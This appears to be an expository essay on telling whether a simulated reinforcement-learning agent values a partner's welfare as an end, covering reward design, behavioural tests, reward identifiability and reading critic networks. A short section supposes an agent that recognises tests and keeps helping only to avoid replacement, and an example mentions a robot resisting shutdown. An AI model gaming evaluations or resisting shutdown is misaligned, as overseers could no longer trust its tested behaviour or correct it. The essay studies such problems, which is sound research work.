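# Reading a simulated agent's learned values to see whether it cares about others as an end

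## What would it mean for a simulated agent to care about another as an end?

Researchers who study cooperation sometimes train simulated agents that share a small world, where they search for food, lose energy and can help one another. Suppose one agent gathers food and gives part of it to a partner. While the partner is healthy, it sometimes brings back food that the agent could not have reached alone. Over many rounds of training, the agent learns to feed the partner reliably. Then the world changes, or the agent becomes more capable, and the agent can reach all the food by itself. Does it keep feeding the partner?

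If the agent values its partner's health only for the food it gets in return, it should stop feeding the partner once it no longer depends on it, perhaps after a delay, whereas an agent that values the partner's health apart from the food should continue. While the agent still depends on the partner, both kinds of agent can act exactly alike, which is when a designer would most like to know which kind they have built. The designer of a simulated agent can read every number in it, including its estimates of how well things will go, the signal that trained it and the activity inside its networks. Whether those numbers can show which kind of agent it is depends on what "caring about another as an end" could mean for a program.

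Philosophers have long asked this question about humans. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the standard account, in which everyone agrees that people often help others, but they disagree about why. Defenders of altruism hold that people sometimes act from an ultimate desire for another person's well-being, while defenders of egoism hold that all ultimate desires are self-interested. Another entry in the encyclopedia offers a plain case of altruism, in which someone gives a book because the recipient will enjoy it and find it useful. The opposite of an ultimate desire is an instrumental one. In a 1998 book that the philosopher John Brunero examines, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson define an instrumental desire as wanting something *solely* as a means to satisfying another desire. The word "solely" matters because someone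 could easily want a partner's health both for its own sake and as a means to something else.

None of this carries over directly to a program, because there is no agreed method for finding a desire in a neural network, let alone an ultimate one. But there are at least three checkable definitions that could be used instead. In each, "welfare" means whatever variable the designer uses to measure how well the partner fares, such as its energy, its health, or its own reward. In the *reward sense*, the partner's welfare is an end if the designer included it in the quantity that training maximises. In the *decision sense*, it is an end if it affects the agent's choices even when its other effects on the agent, such as the food, are held fixed. In the *persistence sense*, it is an end if it still affects those choices after the agent has learned further in a world without those other effects.

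### Reward, value and the parts of an agent

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the *reward* after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. A designer chooses the reward function, the rule that determines the reward, such as 1 for each piece of food eaten and 0 otherwise.

Training pushes the agent towards a high *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps later counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a unit of food counts 1 now, 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 ten steps later.

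The *value function* gives the return that the agent can expect from each state of its world:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the state, r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. A state can have a high value but no reward of its own. For example, standing at the door of a full larder feeds nobody, but it reliably leads to food. Without rewards, values would have nothing to predict, but the agent bases its choices on values.

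Nobody can compute the value function exactly except in very small worlds, so a neural network called the *critic* learns to estimate it. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate for the previous state slightly towards the reward received plus γ times its estimate for the new state. The *actor*, or policy, chooses actions, and training uses the critic's estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The actor and critic often share most of their components. In the food-sharing agents in Yoshida and Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a single network with a memory feeds both the value estimate and the probability of each action. Some agents also have a *reward model*, a network that learns to predict reward, often from recorded choices between outcomes.

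An ordinary critic gives one number per state, and that number adds together all the ways a healthy partner contributes to future reward. This makes it hard to tell from the number whether the agent values its partner as an end or as a means.

### Writing another's welfare into the training

The most direct way to make another's welfare an end in the reward sense is to add it to the reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this with a weighted sum. For one other agent whose reward function the designer knows, it comes to

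r = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂

where r₁ is now the acting agent's own reward and r₂ the other's. They call the weights "caring coefficients". Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives an ordinary self-centred agent, and α₁ = 0 gives one that ignores its own reward altogether. In between, an agent that has borrowed a tool has a reason to carry it back if another worker needs it, even though the walk costs something.

Yoshida and Man couple bodily needs in the same way. Only one of their two agents, the Possessor, can reach the food, and at each step it either eats or passes the food to the Partner. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 a step. Reward comes from reducing a "drive", a measure of how far the body is from its preferred state, and in the coupled version the Possessor's drive is its own plus 0.5 times the Partner's. Bringing the Partner back from low energy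 is therefore worth half as much to the Possessor as its own recovery. With the coupling, the Possessor learned to pass food and both agents stayed alive for long stretches. Without it, the Possessor rarely passed any food. Yoshida and Man built this world so that eating was always better for the Possessor's own body and the Partner had no way to return the favour, so sharing could hardly be a means to some other benefit. The feeder that depends on its partner is harder to interpret because sharing can benefit it in return.

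Another design in *Be Considerate* pays the agent for the state in which it leaves the world. The acting agent works alone until it finishes, and its last reward includes a bonus:

γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here s′ is the final state, each V is a value function that those who come afterwards might have, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The bonus is thus the expected future return of others. Small changes to the formula change what the agent has reason to do. If the bonus counts each V(s′) only up to its level at the start, the agent loses reward by leaving others worse off on average but gains none by leaving them better off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that when the others' prospects are bad enough to make the bonus negative, the agent can avoid it by never finishing. They prove that the agent will finish if its own reward is negative at every step, future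 rewards count in full, and some reliable way of finishing exists, since stalling would then lower its total reward without limit. An agent that stalls forever to avoid a negative bonus does have others' welfare in its reward function, but it would be strange to call its stalling concern for them.

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, take a different route and leave the reward alone. Their starting point is the deep Q-network, or DQN, an agent with no separate actor: it estimates the value of each available action and picks the highest. Their Empathic DQN keeps two such estimates. One, Q, learns from the agent's own rewards in the ordinary way. For the other, the program builds an imaginary state in which the agent and its neighbour have changed places, and uses Q to estimate how good it would be to stand there. The second estimate then learns towards

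β · (own value) + (1 − β) · (discounted value in the other's place)

and the agent acts on this second estimate. The weight β is the agent's selfishness, and β = 1 gives back the ordinary DQN.

In one test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 for each step it stays in working order, for up to 500 steps. When they collide, either can hurt the other, depending on their positions. A hurt cat leaves the room, and the cat is the only danger there, so a selfish robot benefits from hurting it. Robots with a lower β hurt fewer cats, but they learned more slowly and survived less well. In a second test, a robot and a human collect batteries. The first battery each collects is worth 1.0, the next 0.9, and so on. Equal weights divided the batteries most evenly, while β = 0.25 left the robot with less than the human.

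Strictly, the empathic robot weighs its own prospects in the cat's position. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that these can differ from the cat's interests, since plugging itself into a wall may benefit a robot but not a cat. The swap of positions is also hand-built, and it uses the cat's position even when the robot cannot see the cat.

Even if the swap worked perfectly, the robot's reward function would contain no term for the cat, and if anything would favour hurting it. The cat's welfare would therefore not be an end for the robot in the reward sense, yet it would still guide what the robot does. Bussmann and colleagues in effect say that the robot learns to maximise an estimate of both agents' combined rewards. That is a fair description of the whole arrangement but not of the reward function, so anyone who checked only the reward function would misjudge the robot.

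### Ends that show in choices

An agent can also be rewarded for its partner's health without learning to protect it. If partners never fall ill during training, the health term adds the same amount to the reward at every step, whatever the agent does, so training doesn't favor actions that protect the partner over actions that neglect it. If this agent is then moved to a world where partners can starve, it may well walk past them. The partner's health is an end for the agent in the reward sense, but it doesn't affect the agent's choices. This is an example of the wider gap between the reward an agent is trained on and the goal it pursues.

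So the decision sense needs its own test. A useful place to begin is the account of intention that Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, work out for artificial agents. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would have been just as good for it, had that alternative guaranteed the same outcome. Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would leave the watering can in the shed, so she intends the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Guaranteeing the car's destruction would not make him any less keen on the fire, so the car is a side effect. The formal version compares two policies, the one the agent follows (π) and an alternative (π̂):

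expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with outcomes Y set to what π would have produced

Utility is the quantity the agent tries to maximise, and Y must be the smallest set of outcomes for which the inequality holds. Requiring the smallest set matters when motives are mixed. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, look good to her friends and get the tax deduction, and none of these reasons would have been enough alone. All three outcomes count as intended, but the newsletter she also receives does not.

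This separates what an agent intends from side effects, but it does not separate ends from means, and Ward and colleagues do not want it to. Their coffee-fetching robot also intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it would skip any of these steps whose result was already guaranteed. The same reasoning applies to the feeder. If the partner were guaranteed to stay healthy without being fed, an agent that wants only the returned food would stop feeding it, and so would an agent that wants only the partner's health, which means that both intend the partner's health.

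Telling whether an agent values an outcome as an end or as a means requires cutting the link between the outcome and its further effects, then checking whether the agent still responds to the outcome. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) do this with causal diagrams in *Discovering Agents*. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that learns from repeated trials will adapt to changes in the ice and in where the cheese tends to be. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram, so there is no link to cut,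 and the mouse still responds to it. Kenton and colleagues call a link that survives this test "terminal" and take such links to mark what an agent cares about for its own sake.

For the feeder, the corresponding step is to stop the partner's health from affecting the food or anything else the agent gains from a healthy partner, then see whether the agent's choices still respond to what happens to the partner's health.

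The phrase "anything else the agent gets" causes a problem if the diagram shows reward as a separate item downstream of health. Cutting everything downstream then cuts the reward too, so no agent could have any end except reward. This is close to the egoist's claim that people who help others are really after the warm feeling. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats utility as a function of the variables in the diagram, not as a separate step in the causal chain, which avoids the problem. When a reward function counts a partner's health as good, the reward is then not a further effect of health, as a delivery of food would be. The right way to apply the decision sense therefore seems to be to hold fixed the food, the protection and whatever else comes through the partner, and leave the reward function in place. This requires some care over which utility functions to admit,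 since the same work notes that with no restriction on them, anything can count as an agent.

A second complaint is about the diagrams. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues rely on "mechanism" variables, which set how slippery the ice is or where the cheese tends to be, without defining what makes a variable a mechanism. If the same system is drawn with and without these variables, the method finds an agent in one diagram and none in the other. This is probably less damaging than it sounds for a simulation, because the designer wrote the rules and knows which parameters govern food and health. The objection is more serious for a system that nobody designed variable by variable.

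### Habit, further learning and persistence

An agent that has fed its partner for a hundred thousand steps will not stop as soon as the link is cut and the food stops coming. Its critic still assigns a high value to a healthy partner, and its actor still tends to feed, because neither has been updated on experience from after the change. For a while, then, the partner's health affects the agent's choices even though the agent gets nothing in return. Someone who tests the agent during that time could mistake habit for caring about the partner as an end.

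Once training is over, an agent can keep its old behaviour forever, even if its environment changes. Kenton and colleagues observe that most reinforcement-learning agents would adopt a different policy only after retraining in the changed environment, because the finished policy is frozen. They therefore treat the training process as the agent, and generally not the finished policy. Likewise, their mouse gets repeated trials under the new conditions before anyone checks its behaviour. This makes their test stricter than the decision sense above, and close to the persistence sense.

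An agent whose learning has been frozen may keep feeding a partner that gives nothing back until the simulation ends, which may make it look devoted. If its training resumes without the returned food, the critic's value estimate for a healthy partner will gradually fall, and the agent will stop feeding if feeding reduces its reward at all. An agent with the partner's health in its reward will keep feeding through the same training, because each step with a healthy partner still adds reward. Even the empathic robot, whose reward has no term for the cat, would keep sparing cats as long as its designers kept the rule that swaps the robot's place with the cat's.

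However, whether care persists depends on the further training. If a designer deletes the health term from the reward and continues training, the second feeder should stop feeding too. Care in the persistence sense survives the loss of the partner's usefulness, which is the loss that threatened the partner in the first place, but it need not survive a change to the reward.

### Agents S and C

Two agents, S and C, are simple enough to work out by hand. They show why it is harder than it sounds to tell from an agent's learned values whether it cares about another as an end. Each has a partner that is either permanently healthy or permanently ill, and both agents use a discount factor of 0.9.

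S's only reward is 1 for each unit of food. A healthy partner brings it one unit with probability 0.2 at each step, and an ill partner brings nothing. C gets no food from its partner, but its reward function gives it 0.2 for each step at which the partner is healthy and nothing when the partner is ill. Suppose the rest of each agent's reward doesn't depend on the partner.

In the reward sense there is no puzzle here. The partner's health is an end for C and a means for S, and anyone who can see the two reward functions can tell. But suppose an investigator has only the trained agents and opens their critics. For S, a healthy partner means an average of 0.2 units of food at each step from now on, so its contribution to the return is

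0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 + … = 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.0

The sum for C is the same term by term, except that the 0.2 is certain rather than an average. S gets nothing on most steps and a whole unit on about one in five, while C gets a steady 0.2. A critic that estimates expected return captures only the average, so its estimates don't reflect this difference. With accurate critics, either agent would give up anything worth less than 2.0 to have a healthy partner instead of an ill one. Both critics value the partner's health at 2.0, but only in S's critic does that value come from future food.

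## How much can behaviour alone reveal about why an agent helps?

Suppose an investigator can only watch the two agents and can't inspect either critic. S and C will each give up as much as 2.0 to have a healthy partner instead of an ill one. Watching for longer won't distinguish them, because they treat their partners identically as long as their worlds stay the same. The investigator has to change something in those worlds and see whether the help continues.

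### Removing the payoff or raising the price

Psychologists have long run tests of this kind on animals. In a *devaluation* test, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat, for example by letting it eat its fill. The rat stops pressing if it was doing so to get food, but carries on if it was pressing out of habit. In a *contingency* test, the food keeps its value but now arrives whether or not the rat presses.

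Other tests increase the effort needed to get a reward. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) describes several from animal research. In one, the number of responses needed for each reward rises from 2 to 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, and the point at which the animal gives up measures how strongly it wants the reward. In another, a barrier blocks the arm of a maze that holds the larger of two rewards. The experimenters make the barrier harder to cross, or shrink the reward behind it, until the animal chooses the other reward.

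These tests differ in what they can show about S and C. Suppose the investigator arranges for food to arrive with probability 0.2 at each step whether or not the partner is healthy. S gets as much food as before, but the amount no longer depends on the partner's health, so once S has learned this it will give up nothing for a healthy partner. C will still give up as much as 2.0. Devaluing the food would have a similar effect on S only if S had a body like that of Yoshida and Man's Possessor, which gains from eating only when its energy is low. As it stands, S gets a reward of 1 for every unit of food, however much it has eaten.

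Raising the sacrifice required to help, however, doesn't separate S from C, because both stop helping when it reaches 2.0. If S's partner brought food with probability 0.4, its health would be worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.0 to S, and S would make sacrifices that C refused. This test measures how much an agent values its partner's health, and an agent can value that health highly because the partner is useful.

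Habit can be mistaken for care in the other two tests. Psychologists take it as a sign of habit when a rat keeps pressing a lever after the payoff has gone, and an agent may keep helping for the same reason. The investigator can separate habit from care by guaranteeing the partner's health without the agent's help, as in Ward and colleagues' test of intention. An agent that helped for the sake of the partner's health should then stop, and one that helped out of habit should continue.

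### The tall agent and the short agent

Mao and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a person who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. One could test the volunteer's motive by sending the date to work elsewhere, which removes the reward, or by lengthening the shifts, which makes volunteering more demanding. Their experiment on simulated agents uses only the second method.

Two agents look for fruit in a small two-dimensional world. The tall agent can pick fruit from both trees and shrubs and can digest all of it, but it can't tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit and can pick only from shrubs, where it succeeds in 30% of its attempts. It can't tell trees from shrubs, so it may try to pick fruit it can't reach. The tall agent can feed itself, but the short agent needs help to get yellow fruit from trees. Mao and colleagues count one act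 of helping each time the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picks and drops it, and the short agent eats it.

In the easiest version of this world, the two kinds of fruit grow side by side. In the others, a desert separates a red patch from a yellow one. The tall agent can't eat while crossing, so helping should mean giving up more food when the desert is wider. The desert was 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 units wide in training, and 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20 in the tests. The tests therefore included some widths between those used in training and some beyond them.

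The agents' network weights stayed fixed during the tests. But each agent had a memory that carried information between steps, and training on many different deserts had given it the chance to learn to adjust to the one it was in. This avoids part of the problem with frozen agents.

The short agent learned from its own food alone. The tall agent's reward had a second term:

r′ = r_tall − β · max(r̃_tall − r̃_short, 0)

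Here r_tall is the tall agent's reward for eating at the current step. Each r̃ is a running total of one agent's rewards, in which past rewards fade by 2.5% a step. The tall agent therefore receives a penalty whenever it has recently eaten better than the short agent, and β sets the size of the penalty. This dislike of being ahead is called *advantageous inequity aversion*. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

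The agent with the largest weight consistently helped more than the one with the middle weight as the desert widened. The agent with the smallest weight didn't help at all once helping became harder.

Mao and colleagues don't conclude that the first agent was the most moral. Their test requires an agent to be relatively insensitive to cost when it is helping, but to respond normally to cost when it is doing something morally neutral. They didn't run the neutral half, so an agent that keeps crossing the desert may just be inflexible. They say they can't yet draw any conclusion about these agents' moral cognition, and they doubt that the agents would behave differently if the short agent weren't there.

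Some of the difference could also come from chance in training, since there was only one agent per weight. More importantly, none of the three was built to help for a payoff. All of them had a term for the short agent in their reward, and they differed only in the size of that term. The experiment found that help lasted longer at higher weights, but it didn't include an agent like S that helps because its partner is useful.

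The reward is also a strange stand-in for concern. One fruit adds 1 to the tall agent's running total, then 0.975 at the next step, then about 0.95, and so on. These amounts sum to 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40. By the printed formula, a tall agent that stays ahead gains 1 from eating a fruit and loses up to 40β in later penalties, before discounting, which is up to 30 at the largest weight and 10 at the smallest. The tall agent can reduce the penalty by feeding the short agent or by eating less, which may not help the short agent. Once the tall agent is no longer ahead, the penalty is zero and the short agent's meals stop affecting the tall agent's reward.

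Mao and colleagues counted acts of helping, which rules out the possibility that the tall agents were merely fasting. But the count doesn't show how much reward those agents gave up by crossing the desert. If an agent is well ahead and eating would lower its total reward, it sacrifices little by walking a long way without food. The agent with the largest weight may have crossed the widest deserts partly because it lost the least by going without food.

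Later experiments on simulated agents have tended to vary how the agent is built rather than how much it gives up to help. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) both report that helping appeared when the partner's bodily state fed into the agent's own regulation, but not when the agent merely had access to that state. In these cases the researchers know the motive because they designed it into the agent.

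With language models, we can infer much less from the trainer's reward about why a model helps in a given situation, so we have to rely more on behavioural evidence. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) separates altruism that requires a sacrifice from altruism that doesn't, and finds that models fall into two distinct types in social dilemmas. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, found that language-model agents with separate tasks helped one another less when they had fewer turns. Like the desert, a shortage of turns shows how much an agent will give up to help, but not whether it would help a partner that was no use to it.

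### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Cutting the link to food works on S and C because the investigator already knows that food and health are the only candidates. Someone who starts from behaviour alone has to consider every reward function that could have produced it. Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward that makes the observed behaviour stand out as clearly as possible from the alternatives, but that reward may not be the one the agent was trained on.

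Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a whole family of changes to the reward that leave optimal behaviour alone. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a *potential*, to each state, and add this to the reward at every step:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Designers add *shaping rewards* like this to help agents learn faster. They don't change which behaviour is best, because they cancel out over time. Over the first two steps, starting from state s₀ and passing through s₁ to s₂, the agent collects

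γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

and the potential of the middle state has gone. As the steps continue, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did afterwards. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant, no other change is safe in every environment.

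To see how this affects a critic, suppose S's acts can change its partner's health. A healthy partner stays healthy unless S neglects it, and looking after it does not reduce S's reward. An ill partner stays ill until S cures it, which reduces S's reward by 1. A healthy partner is still worth 2.0 in food, while an ill one is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 0.8, because S's best option is to cure it immediately and collect food from the next step on.

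Now add a shaping reward with Φ = −2 when the partner is healthy and Φ = 0 when it is ill.

| Partner now | Partner at the next step | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| healthy | healthy | 0.9 × (−2) − (−2) = 0.2 |
| healthy | ill | 0.9 × 0 − (−2) = 2.0 |
| ill | healthy | 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −1.8 |
| ill | ill | 0 |

S now gets the same reward as C for a healthy partner, 0.2 a step. But S also gets 2.0 if the partner falls ill, which is exactly what 0.2 a step for ever is worth. If S cures the partner, it loses 1.8, which is exactly what the healthy steps that follow are worth. Overall, the shaping reward gives S no reason to protect or harm its partner.

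The shaping reward still changes the critic's estimates. The value of a healthy partner rises from 2.0 to 4.0, while the value of an ill one stays at −1 − 1.8 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 0.8. The difference between them grows from 1.2 to 3.2, but S behaves exactly as before, curing its partner whenever the penalty for doing so is below 1.8.

If the partner now stops bringing food and S learns this, the learned values become quite misleading. The shaped S values a healthy partner at 2.0 and an ill one at 0, but it leaves an ill partner alone because a cure would yield −1 − 1.8 + 0.9 × 2.0 = −1. C values a healthy partner at 2.0 and an ill one at 0.8, and it cures its partner. S's critic therefore shows a larger gap between health and illness than C's does, even though S is the agent that leaves its partner ill.

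Watching the agent learn may not reveal the shaping reward either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with action values based on the same potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning and behave indistinguishably under a broad class of methods for choosing actions. Behaviour that seems to come from a reward for health could therefore come from the agent's initial values instead.

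### Why S and C look alike even to a perfect observer

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much doubt each kind of evidence leaves even with unlimited data. Watching an agent that always acts optimally leaves the most room, because its choices reveal which action is best but not by how much. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. If it chooses worse actions less often the more they would cost it, and in a precisely known way, then the frequency of each mistake shows how bad that action is. In a single environment, this still leaves two kinds of doubt. One is shaping. The other, which Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, moves reward around among the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. (The S′ is their symbol for the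 next state and has nothing to do with agent S.)

S and C differ in just this way. If C were placed in S's world and its reward ignored the food that its partner brings, S would still receive occasional whole units of reward and C a steady 0.2. But each action in each state would have the same average reward for both agents, so no one could tell them apart in that world by watching them, however long they watched.

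S and C have the same action values, so even an investigator who read them perfectly couldn't tell which agent cares about its partner's health as an end. Reading them perfectly would expose the shaping reward, though, since a different potential gives different action values. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete and exact set of action values determines the reward except for redistribution.

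Good behaviour before an environment changes can't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any change in how an environment responds to actions and any average reward one chooses, there is a reward function that looks the same as the true one before the change but gives the chosen average wherever the change applies. The proof needs rewards that depend on the next state, as S's reward does, since S is rewarded when food arrives.

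All this assumes that the agent is reasonably good at getting what its reward favours. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. If the planner can be anything, any reward fits any behaviour. An agent that feeds its partner might want the partner healthy and be good at keeping it healthy, or it might want the partner dead and reliably choose the worst possible means.

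Nobody would take the second explanation seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is barely more complicated than the first, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the length of the shortest program that describes the agent. They also find simpler explanations that are just as useless, such as an agent that wants nothing but whose planner produces the observed behaviour regardless. They admit that a contrived programming language could make the sensible explanation the shortest, but they see no reason to expect this from an ordinary one. So people who infer each other's motives must be using assumptions that don't come from behaviour.

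This worry seems much less serious for a simulated agent than for a human. The designer knows which algorithm trained the agent and can measure how well it performs, and so can rule out a planner that always picks the worst option. Smaller errors are harder to rule out. The behavioural models researchers usually use assume an agent is optimal apart from some noise, and AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that this will be wrong in most situations. A half-trained agent might neglect its partner simply because it hasn't yet learned what food does for the partner.

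### How far do new environments narrow the choice?

Watching the agent in more than one world separates S from C. If the partner brings food with probability 0.05 instead of 0.2, the partner's health is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 to S and still 2.0 to C. The cost test becomes useful here, because the most reward S will give up to help falls by 1.5 while C's limit stays the same.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence reduces doubt about an agent's reward whenever each source rules out something the other doesn't. They suggest using several environments, because most sources leave similar doubts within a single one. Armstrong and Mindermann report a 2016 result by Amin and Singh for the extreme case, in which someone watches an optimal agent in environments with every possible set of rules. That observer could determine the agent's reward except for an added constant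 and a positive multiplier, neither of which affects what the agent prefers.

But in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, reward depends only on the current state and action. A shaping reward also depends on the next state, and it cancels out under any environment's rules. As long as the discount stays at 0.9, S's behaviour in a new environment will not reveal the shaping reward it was given.

A new discount will distinguish the shaped S from the plain S. Suppose the designer retrains S with the same rewards but a discount of 0.5. Keeping the partner healthy forever now brings 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4 in shaping rewards and another 0.4 in food, while letting it fall ill brings 2.0 at once. The shaped S will neglect its partner, and the plain S will keep looking after it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show more generally that two different discounts, or sufficiently different environments, can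 resolve the ambiguity for agents whose training also rewards some randomness in their choices.

The doubt about shaping matters mainly to someone who reads the critic. It hardly matters to the partner, because a shaping reward never changes what an optimal agent does as long as the discount stays the same, so it can't make an agent that would protect its partner desert it instead. Whether the agent is like S or like C does matter to the partner, and cutting the link between health and food can test this.

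However, the investigator has to cut every link through which the partner's health benefits S. A healthy partner might also warn S of danger or keep rivals away from S's food. If the test removes the deliveries but leaves the warnings, S will go on helping and look like C. Watching S in every possible environment would reveal this, but an investigator can try only a few, and only those that someone has thought of. The agent also needs time to learn in each new environment.

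### Tests that an agent can recognise

An agent's behaviour can depend on anything it perceives, including signs that it is in a test. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, a desert wider than 15 units appeared only in the tests. An agent could respond differently to such a desert without knowing what a test is. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour in one set of situations does not guarantee how it will behave in a very different set.

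A more capable agent could have a reason to behave differently. Suppose the designer replaces any agent that abandons its partner in a test, and S can recognise the test and foresee being replaced. S then has a good reason to keep its partner healthy until the test ends, because it would get no more food if it were replaced. This is the same kind of reason it had for helping in the first place.

Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about right and wrong, which could let them imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, warns that this may happen and calls for adversarial tests to help distinguish imitation from understanding.

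In a simulation, the designer can at least make the test hard to spot by having the partner deliver food less often partway through an ordinary run, while everything else looks the same. S has to notice that less food is coming, or its behaviour would have no reason to change, but it needn't be able to tell that someone arranged the shortage.

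## What does a critic contain, and how can it be read?

An investigator with access to the critic can give it an input with a healthy partner, then one with an ill partner, and compare the two numbers it outputs. They don't need to run the simulation, change S's world and wait for S to notice. What the numbers mean depends on how the critic was trained.

### How a critic learns

Most critics learn through small corrections after each step, a method called *temporal-difference learning*. As a formula, the correction for a step from state s to state s′ with reward r is:

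V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate V(s) moves towards r + γV(s′), which uses more information than V(s) because it includes the reward just received. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the same rule for action values, with the value of the best next action in place of V(s′).

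Suppose S and C learn with a step size of 0.1, and the part of each estimate that comes from having a healthy partner starts at 0. If S's partner brings food on the first step, this part of S's estimate rises to 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.1. C's reward is 0.2, so its estimate rises to 0.02. After many steps, both estimates settle around 2.0. From there, a delivery raises S's estimate by 0.1 × (1 + 1.8 − 2.0) = 0.08, and a step without one lowers it by 0.02. Deliveries come on one step in five, so the rises and falls cancel out on average. C's estimate stops changing, because 0.2 + 1.8 is exactly 2.0. Someone who watched the training could tell the agents apart by the jumps in S's estimate, but both finished critics contain only an estimate of about 2.0.

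The rule used to train a critic adds the immediate reward to the value of the next state, and training does not record how much each contributed. A critic therefore gives weight to anything that helps predict return, whether it is an end, a means or something that merely accompanies reward. For example, a video-game critic in *Understanding RL Vision* seemed to track how much of a level remained by using background objects, which merely accompany reward.

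### Changing the input and sharing out the credit

The most direct way to read a critic is with a *counterfactual state*, a recorded state with only one feature changed. The investigator freezes the network, runs it on both versions and subtracts one output from the other. For S and C, changing the partner from healthy to ill lowers the output by 2.0. Since nothing else changed, the critic's output must depend on the partner's health, but the investigator can't tell why from the difference alone.

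The same feature can also be worth different amounts in different states. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, define the value of a chess piece in a given position as the change in a chess engine's evaluation when the piece is removed. They had to skip some pieces, because removing one that shields the king can produce an illegal position. They then trained a network to predict these values. For a black bishop on the same square in two positions, the network predicted a value of about 4.5 pawns where White's pawns blocked it and 9.5 pawns where it supported an attack.

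*Attribution* divides the critic's output among all the features of a state at once. One common method uses *Shapley values*, from game theory. Beechey and colleagues illustrate them with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority, but none can do so alone. The method adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes, which gives each party a third of the credit. For a critic, the features of the state replace the parties, and the total to be shared is the difference between the critic's prediction given every feature and its prediction given none.

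The credit each feature gets can depend on how we estimate the critic's prediction when some features are unknown. Suppose half of all partners are healthy, and all of the healthy ones and none of the others wear a green badge. S's critic uses only the partner's health. It predicts 1.0 on average and 2.0 for a healthy partner, so there is 1.0 of credit to divide between health and the badge. One method fills in unknown features with values that usually go with the known ones. The badge then reveals the partner's health, so it gets 0.5 of the credit even though the critic doesn't use it. Another method fills in unknown features independently of the known ones. This correctly gives health all of the credit, but it requires running the critic on healthy partners without badges, which were never among its inputs before.

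Beechey and colleagues stress that attributing a critic's output explains its prediction, not the agent's behavior or the return it gets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives separate calculations for the predicted return and the real expected return. If S's critic predicts too high a return when the partner is healthy, the two calculations will give different results.

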